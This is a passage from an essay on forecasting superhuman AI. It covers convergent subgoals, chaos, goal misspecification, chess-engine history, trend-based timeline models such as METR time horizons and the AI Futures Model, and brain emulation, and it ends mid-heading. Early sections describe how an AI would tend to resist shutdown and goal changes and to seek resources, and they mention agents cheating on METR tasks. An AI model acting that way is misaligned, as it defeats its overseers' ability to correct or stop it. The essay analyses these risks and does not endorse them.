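In chess, everyone knows that the players want to win. To predict outcomes elsewhere, a forecaster needs some idea of what a superhuman system would aim for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), gives three reasons to think forecasters can have some idea of these aims.

If designers can reliably give a system a particular goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. People might also be able to predict the goals of a system made from a human mind, such as a brain emulation, because it might keep that person's motives. Bostrom cautions that those motives might not survive the copying or later enhancements.

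The remaining reason for this view is that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses it as one of five predictions. A system that plans to bring about some result has a reason to stay on, because the result becomes less likely if someone switches it off. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it will stop working towards the result if someone changes the goal. Better reasoning and more money, energy and computing power would help with most plans. The system needn't value any of these things for their own sake.

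Researchers call these convergent subgoals. Bostrom thinks they become more useful for prediction as a system gets smarter, because a smarter system is more likely to notice what would help it.

Similarly, a chess novice who can't guess any of an engine's moves can predict that it will usually end up with more pieces, because extra pieces help with nearly every plan. The engine will still give up its queen when that wins the game, and a convergent subgoal is likewise a tendency with exceptions. The tendency is weaker in systems with small or short-lived goals. A program whose only goal is to finish one calculation within a few hours has little use for a power station. Where the argument does apply, it gives the same prediction for a system whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to cover the planet with factories, at least in the early stages. A forecaster who knows only that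 a system will seek resources therefore knows very little about how it will use them.

### Knowing the goal

The passenger expects to reach the airport because of what they know about the driver's intentions, planning ability and familiarity with the city. In an entry for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people can't assume they have equivalent knowledge about an advanced AI. They consider three things its "goal" might be.

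The goal may be just a summary of how the system behaves, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that using such a goal to predict behaviour is circular. The goal may instead be something the system learns during training, but then people may be wrong about what it learned. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers think it has learned to solve labyrinths, but once someone lets it out and gives it access to paint, it starts painting the ground red. Or engineers may write the goal directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that knowing such a goal would solve the problem, but today's most promising systems acquire their behaviour through training and have no goal of this kind.

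The charge of circularity is too strong. A rabbit's past meals are evidence about its future meals, even before anyone sees the future ones. The robot example is a much better objection, because the robot's behaviour in training was consistent with two different goals, and the difference appeared only when its situation changed. A superhuman system would probably have many options it never had during training.

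Yudkowsky can accept all this, because he claims only that if a capable enough system is steering towards a result, we should expect that result. The objection is about whether anyone will be able to say what the result is. For most forecasts about superhuman AI, nobody can yet, so convergent subgoals are the main basis for predicting outcomes.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that predicting whether such a system is safe may be impossible. They assume that no intelligent system can know with certainty, before it deliberates, what it will decide. If people had a simple method for predicting whether the system would do harm, the system could apply the method to itself and learn the answer before deliberating. This would contradict their assumption, so they conclude that no such method exists.

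But a useful forecast doesn't have to be certain. In one of their examples, a person deciding between pasta and ratatouille for dinner may not know which they will choose, but can be very confident that it won't be gravel. People often know the rough outcome of their own deliberation in advance, and the argument gives no reason why they couldn't know the rough outcome of a machine's.

### No rulebook

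A chess program makes only legal moves and, as Arbital notes, won't reach out and knock over the board. A superhuman system acting in the world would have no list of legal moves to choose from.

This makes its actions even harder to predict than an engine's. The effect on outcomes is less clear. The airport trip also takes place in the open world, and the passenger can predict where it ends without knowing the route. Extra options generally help a capable agent reach its goal. But the people who oppose it also have options that no rulebook lists, and the goal may be impossible, like driving to an island airport when the only bridge is down.

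The bigger problem is that superhuman systems have no record of contests with humanity. An Elo rating summarises a long record of games against known opponents, so a forecaster can check whether players 750 points ahead win nearly every time. Without such a record, a forecaster can reasonably say that a superhuman system would probably achieve its goals, but a figure such as 97% would have to come from judgement rather than from a formula like Elo's.

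### Chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some things are unpredictable however intelligent the predictor is, because small uncertainties grow exponentially in chaotic systems. Weather simulations are fairly accurate for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical averages.

Better measurement helps only a little. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely gives only ten more days of useful forecasts, and a million times more precisely gives twenty. Quantum physics also limits how precise any measurement can be. Heninger and Johnson conclude that even a machine with unlimited computing power could not be very good at some tasks. They suggest that predicting human behaviour may be one of them, since single neurons and small networks of neurons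 can behave chaotically. If so, manipulating people might be harder for a superhuman system.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong who replied to *Superintelligence is not omniscience* mostly accept its physics but question what follows from it. Expert pinball players can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, so they keep it in the parts of the table where they can control it. People can't predict next month's weather, but they build houses that cope with most of it. A good planner would avoid plans that depend on unpredictable details. One commenter points out that ordinary people already manipulate each other without a precise model of the brain.

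Steering works only while the agent can keep observing and correcting. Once the agent loses contact, a chaotic system will drift off course. One commenter adds that other agents can make their own corrections to cancel the effects of a small push. So a forecaster should be more confident that a superhuman system will succeed at something it can adjust as it goes, such as running a company, than at something that depends on a single action whose effects must unfold correctly for years. The chaos argument is a strong objection to stories in which a machine arranges a long chain of coincidences, but a much weaker reason to think the machine would fail.

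Heninger and Johnson note that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict its exact course, as when they use climate records to predict typical weather. This fails when the statistics themselves change unpredictably, as they may well do in human societies.

### Success at the wrong thing

Confidence that a system will reach its goal is reassuring only to people who like the goal. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that as a system becomes more capable, predictions of its goal must become more accurate. Training might give a system a goal that is close to what its designers intended but that leaves out something they care about. A weak system with this goal may do mostly useful work, but a stronger one can pursue it far enough to badly harm whatever the goal omits.

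If the city in the airport example had two airports and the driver misunderstood which one the passenger wanted, a better driver would only reach the wrong one faster. The passenger could correctly predict that they would reach the driver's destination, but that forecast would be of little use.

This objection succeeds against anyone who uses Vingean uncertainty to show that a system is safe, but Yudkowsky doesn't use it that way. He argues that a mistaken goal would be dangerous because the system would predictably achieve it. One partial remedy is to build systems whose goals people can correct, which would give designers several attempts at choosing the right goal. They would still need to predict that the system would keep accepting corrections.

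### Computer chess as a test of arrival forecasts

Chess can also test whether people can predict when a machine will surpass humans. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He and his colleague Allen Newell, who wrote the talk with him, also predicted that within ten years computers would prove an important new theorem and write music of considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements".

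Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes Simon and Newell's reasons at length. They had helped to write a program that discovered proofs of theorems. Another program played a fair game of draughts, and several could handle "the rudiments of chess". Simon admitted that there were still very few successful examples, but research was moving fast. These were reasons to think that machines would improve, but they did not include measurements of how fast chess programs were improving or how far they had to go.

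A computer did not beat the reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997, forty years after the talk. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask Simon where the forecast had appeared. Simon replied that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that, in the same position, he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). That is defensible as a judgment of what machines would eventually do, but the forecast was for ten years, and the chess part took forty.

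By the 1980s forecasters had better evidence, because chess programs had ratings. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) plotted the rating of the best machines rising steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. The inventor Ray Kurzweil projected a similar trend forward in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). He later explained that machines were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human players stayed at roughly the same level, so machines would overtake them in 1998. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997.

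Leading players made worse forecasts of when computers would win, although they understood the moves far better than Kurzweil did. In January 1988 a questioner in Paris asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied "No way". Ten months later, a program called Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who commentated on the 1997 match, had expected Kasparov to win easily, and Seirawan and colleagues record that the result stunned him.

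The trend also held even though people disagreed about its cause. Moravec credits a few good ideas, but mainly a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Simon and his co-author Toshinori Munakata give more weight to chess knowledge, at least for Deep Blue's last year of improvement. Its speed had only doubled since its 1996 match against Kasparov. Each extra move of search multiplied the work by four or five, so doubling the speed let the machine look less than half a move further ahead, counting each side's turn as a move. Yet grandmasters saw a change in the quality of its play. A forecaster could extend the trend line without settling this disagreement, because the ratings reflected hardware and software together.

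A forecaster also did not need to know how the winning machine would work. *ComputerChess History* attributes the failure of the early forecast to the complexity of human thought and the difficulty of modelling it electronically, but Deep Blue won without imitating human thought. Anyone who waited for a convincing model of a grandmaster's mind before predicting a date would have made no prediction before Deep Blue won.

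Vinge worried that exponential gains in hardware would bring only linear gains in what software can do, and chess fits that pattern rather well. If the whole rise in Moravec's chart came from the ten-millionfold increase in search, each tenfold increase added about 270 rating points. This linear progress still carried machines well past the human champion. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found a roughly straight line in a separate series of ratings from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth about four years of normal progress and coincided with both a stronger program and faster test computers.

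One successful forecast is weak evidence, and chess is an easy case to pick in hindsight. Simon and Kurzweil both expected machines to win, but a sceptic could cite David Levy, a chess master who bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and won the bet. Kurzweil's forecast stands out because he had a measured rate of progress and a target on the same scale, the rating of the best human player. Superhuman intelligence has no agreed scale or target, so anyone who wants to date it in the same way must first decide what to measure.

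## The view that arrival can be projected from measured trends

Many people have tried to date human-level or superhuman AI in the way Kurzweil dated the computer's victory at chess. They choose a quantity that is growing steadily, usually exponentially, decide what level would count as success, and work out when the trend will reach it. If a quantity doubles every *T* months, the time it takes to reach a target is

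*t* = *T* × log₂(target/current).

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the target, a forecaster who sets the target eight times too low will be wrong by only three doublings. An error in *T* matters more, since doubling *T* doubles the wait. The formula also assumes that *T* stays constant and that the AI in question appears when the quantity reaches the target. Most objections to these forecasts are to one of those two assumptions.

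### Matching the brain's hardware

Early forecasters measured computing power and took the human brain as their target. In *Robot*, Moravec started from the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. He estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and movement as well as a retina does. The brain is very roughly 100,000 times larger, so he put its power at about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and he expected cheap computers to reach that in the 2020s. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used a figure of 10¹⁶. He thought $1,000 would buy that much computing by about 2020, allowed some extra years for software, and forecast human-level AI in 2029. He then extended the curve to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in one year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence.

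The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005 and 10¹⁶ in 2011, but neither advance produced human-level intelligence. The hardware projections were reasonable, but nobody knew what program the machines would need to run.

The estimate of the brain's computing power was also very uncertain. The minority at Vinge's 1992 workshop thought that the computers of the time might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. That is about 33 doublings, or about fifty years if each takes eighteen months. Even on this view, hardware would match the brain in about 2042 if it kept improving at that pace.

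### Biological anchors

A machine as fast as a brain still has to be trained. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. She used "transformative" to mean having an effect on the world as large as the Industrial Revolution's, which is not the same as superhuman intelligence.

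Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. People have lived about a billion seconds by the age of 32, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person might need 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations, which was her lowest estimate. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, was an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed during evolution. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size with the methods of 2020.

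She then estimated when these amounts would become affordable. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run to grow until it reached about 1% of the largest economy's output. From these estimates she calculated the probability that each anchor's amount would be affordable by a given year, then averaged the probabilities using her weights.

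The lowest and highest anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, or about 56 doublings. Even if affordable computation doubled every year, they would give dates more than half a century apart, so the forecast depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor. Sarma and colleagues give Cotra's median as about 2050, with substantial probability in the 2030s and 2040s.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because progress had been faster than she had assumed and partly because she had adopted a lower threshold, AI that could automate AI research. Sarma and colleagues cite a later analysis that put newer trend data into such models and got a central estimate of around 2030.

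Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains, evolution and AI programs use computation in such different ways that the amount one needs cannot be used to estimate the amount another needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thought that the computation required depends on discoveries about algorithms, which do not come at a steady rate.

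Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the anchors mainly as bounds on the date. If people could afford to repeat all the computation evolution performed, they would very probably have enough to build transformative AI, so it should arrive before then. I. J. Good's generation had no comparable way to estimate a latest date.

This is a fair defence of the highest anchor, but it gives up most of what made the report interesting. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, nobody could afford 10⁴¹ operations until the second half of this century, so that bound is too loose to settle a question about 2050. Her median of 2050 came instead from the weights on the middle anchors, and Yudkowsky's objection undermines those weights.

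### METR's time horizon

Since 2025 many forecasters have preferred to extrapolate a measure of what AI systems can do, rather than computing power, which is an input to AI. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed one such measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. One can write the curve as

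*p* = 1/(1 + (*m*/*h*)^*b*),

where *m* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *m* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which *p* = 0.8, which requires (*m*/*h*)^*b* = 1/4. If *b* were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours would have an 80% horizon of three.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. The agent usually finishes much faster, and its chance of success varies between tasks of that length. When OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, attempted tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

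The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). Growth has been faster since 2024, though people disagree about how much. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's data, estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

Even people who know the data well have underestimated the trend. In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR soon afterwards estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about twelve hours, and that by early March she thought her forecast much too conservative. The estimate's 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3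 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. METR now warns that measurements above sixteen hours with that set of tasks are unreliable.

### A worked example

The 80% horizon is shorter and therefore easier to measure. On 8 May 2026 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records. Take as a target a work-year of 2,000 hours:

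log₂(2,000/3.1) ≈ 9.3 doublings.

If each doubling takes four months, the doublings take 37 months in total, and an AI reaches the target in mid-2029. At seven months each, they take 65 months, and the date moves to late 2031. For an AI not to reach the target by the end of 2050, the doublings would have to average about 32 months, more than four times as long as they took between 2019 and 2025.

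A system that reached this target would complete well-specified software tasks that take a skilled person a year, with an 80% success rate. This is not superhuman intelligence, because the system might still be worse than people at research, politics or teaching, and a company with enough engineers can already complete such tasks without being superhuman.

The example shows that errors in the doubling time matter more than errors in the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the projected date by about five months if the horizon doubles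 every four months. This is much less than the two-year gap between the projections for four-month and seven-month doubling times.

A steady acceleration or slowdown would matter more. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then reach the work-year target after 25 months instead of 37. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, it would take 57 months. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months (4/(1 − 0.9) = 40), so the horizon would pass any finite length by September 2029. That result isn't meant literally, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on a small, steady change in doubling time.

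### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project applies the same idea in a more complex model. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecaster chooses the time horizon such a system would need. The model then calculates how much "effective compute", a measure that combines training compute with software improvements, that horizon requires. It simulates when a company will have that much, then continues the simulation to superintelligence, including the feedback from AI speeding up AI research.

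*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Within months the forecasters reversed part of this delay. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

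By August the group wanted an alternative to time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive.

Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. The full model lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

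The current uplift is hard to estimate. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range that METR found in an experiment, as roughly a lower bound. METR believed its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The average answer in a survey at Anthropic was 4. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used that report to argue that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. If Kokotajlo's other estimates are held fixed, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

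The evidence for the rate of growth is weaker. The figure reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first number is a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues reply that a constant exaggeration would not distort the trend much, which is true as long as enthusiasm inside the company isn't growing too.

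The other new method uses revenue. So far, the leading company's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

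The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is only modest evidence. The same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards answers they already believed. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, after adjusting the model's output by judgement, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
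|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three put the median within four years, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. Brendan Halstead gives a 10% chance that coding will not be fully automated by the start of 2050, and Lifland gives a higher chance. Both widened or delayed the model's forecast because they expected it to contain mistakes or omit bottlenecks. The forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published another update, whose title puts an intelligence explosion in 2027.

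The model has 33 parameters, and one of them can affect the forecast more than most of the others. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see what drives the forecast, but doesn't guarantee that the forecast is correct.

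### Which threshold?

The time horizon required for the Automated Coder is uncertain, but not hopelessly so. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of it from three years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated pace. But he lowered it because a model impressed him, and no measurement shows that a company could do without its engineers once AI had a one-year horizon.

The kind of task matters more than the number of hours. Redwood Research expected AIs to have 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. On those tasks, an AI may already have passed the work-year target, at least at 50% reliability, yet companies still employ programmers. A threshold in hours is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster also specifies the tasks.

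Human completion times cannot provide a scale for superhuman intelligence, because a task that no human could complete has no human completion time. METR could extend the scale by estimating how long a large team would take, but the estimates would get less reliable as the tasks got longer. It already relies on estimates for most of its long tasks, having measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that take eight hours or more. The AI Futures Model avoids the problem by using time horizons only to forecast when coding will be automated, so its dates for superintelligence depend on assumptions about later stages that time-horizon data cannot test.

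### Does the benchmark measure general ability?

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, but most jobs are messier. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because its human testers are more like new contractors than employees who know the project. People still use the graph to argue that AI will soon replace many office workers, which Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes.

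METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differ widely. This is some reason to think that the trend reflects more than coding skill. But companies train AI by reinforcement learning, in which the system is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks, and this works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress on several measures of AI ability sped up in 2024, around when the first "reasoning" models appeared. It cautioned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

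METR's November 2026 update supports this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

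Models may not be equally weak at all kinds of judgement. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste (the ability to tell which experiments are worth running). Those tasks had checkable answers, though, so the results fit the same pattern.

The most direct challenge is Naam's (2026) *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and correcting for that alone would move the work-year target from mid-2029 to early 2031 if horizons double every four months, or from late 2031 to autumn 2034 if they double every seven.

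But Naam also found that between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. A lower starting point delays the projected arrival by a few years, but a longer doubling time can delay it by decades. Four months is a short period for estimating a trend, so this is a reason to watch the internal figures closely rather than to replace METR's trend with them. As of December 2026, the internal figures are probably the best available test of whether benchmark success carries over to real work.

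Even within software, equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A growth rate fitted across that range would overestimate later progress. The best systems now have horizons of many hours, where the relationship is close to linear again, so recent doublings are a better guide than older ones.

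*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader objection that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, the way degrees Celsius do for heat. If so, "exponential progress" describes the chosen measure, not intelligence. A forecaster who accepts this can still predict when the measure will reach a certain value, but cannot assume that the trend will stay exponential, since nothing about intelligence requires it to on this scale. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on its data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. That is a good reason to project an exponential trend over the next few doublings, but a much weaker reason to project one over the next twenty years.

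### Can computing power keep growing?

Much of the past growth in effective compute came from spending, which can't rise at the same rate forever. For example, a hypothetical company that spends $10 billion on computing this year and triples the amount every year would spend $2.4 trillion five years later, about 2% of the world's output. Long before 2050, spending growth would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy. Cheaper chips and better algorithms could still increase effective compute after that, but more slowly than when spending was also rising quickly.

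Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projects that if the length of tasks AIs can complete doubles every 170 days, they would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. The author was not confident in extrapolating that far, because growth in computing power would probably start to slow at around the same time. Automation might also be speeding up research by then, which would tend to offset the effect of that slowdown.

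A slowdown could also come from the way companies divide their computing power. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace to rapid growth in the share used for reinforcement learning. That share could grow very fast because it started small, but it can't exceed 100%. It predicted that slower progress would return in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update did not yet show such a slowdown on tasks that are easy to check.

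The effect of a slowdown on a forecast depends on how far the trend has run before it begins. Suppose that doublings take twice as long from the start of 2030. If they had been taking four months each, an AI would already have reached the work-year target, and the slowdown would not change the date. If they had been taking seven months each, about three doublings would remain, and the date would move from late 2031 to the summer of 2033. To delay it past 2050, each of those three doublings would have to take almost seven years. Rising costs alone seem unlikely to cause so abrupt a slowdown. A lasting international ban or a war that destroyed the leading chip factories might, but the AI Futures Project deliberately leaves government action of that kind out of its forecasts.

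## Brain emulation as a separate route with its own timeline

METR and the AI Futures Project forecast machines that people design and train. A brain emulation would instead copy an existing intelligence. Its builders would scan a human brain, turn the images into a computer model and run the model. Emulation ought to be easier to forecast because people can measure how much work remains against a known target, a brain with about 86 billion neurons, and because the finished machine should behave like a person.

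A brain emulation would have to behave like a particular person, and for the same reasons as that person. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, say that a simulation only has to match a system's outward behaviour, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up a memory of it. An emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

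### Scanning, modelling and running

Scanning at this level of detail destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest branches of neurons are 50 nanometres across or less, so the images must show details about a tenth of that size. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer like the one in nappies to swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size. The connections between neurons are then visible under an ordinary light microscope, and dyes can show which proteins are present.

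Software builds the model by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome, but it doesn't show how easily each neuron fires or how strongly it affects its neighbours. Researchers estimate these properties partly by recording neurons in living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and they expect comprehensive recording of a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult. They propose learning from small animals how structure determines function, then inferring the missing properties for large brains.

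Running the model takes a large computer, a simulated body and an environment for it to sense. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed. Their model wasn't a copy of a human brain. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that they had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells.

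Builders of a brain emulation would need to know the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not how the brain produces thought. This assumes that the workings below some level of detail can be ignored, just as software can emulate an old computer without tracking its electrons. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

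### The 2008 roadmap

Nobody knows which level of detail is enough, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for each of several levels. They then worked out when $1 million would buy it, assuming that computers kept improving at a steady rate. The cautious dates are based on the price trend for ordinary computers, in which a dollar buys ten times as much processing every 6.4 years. The optimistic dates are based on a trend for supercomputers, in which the same gain takes 3.7 years.

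| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Cautious date | Optimistic date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | The firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical currents inside each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Neurotransmitters and other small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Protein concentrations and gene activity as well | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
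| 8 | The states of protein complexes as well | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes are | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Most participants at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought that level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4, which delays the date by 25 years on the optimistic trend and 45 on the cautious one. Moravec and Cotra dated hardware parity using estimates of the brain's power that are close to level 3, because a machine can be as capable as a brain without copying its mechanism.

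These are dates for affordable hardware, and some have already passed. A project with $1 billion could afford the hardware 19 years before the cautious dates, which puts level 4 in 2023. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, reached 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, so the cautious trend was close. Under the optimistic trend, the same computing power would have cost $1 million by 2019, which was badly wrong.

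Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. On the cautious trend, this holds only for a project with about $1 billion to spend, and the date is 2049. But newer estimates of the requirement are lower. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) cites Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for a fairly realistic model that includes electrical currents within neurons. That is about 1/700 of the roadmap's figure for level 5, which would make the date about 18 years earlier on the cautious trend.

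### Sandberg's model

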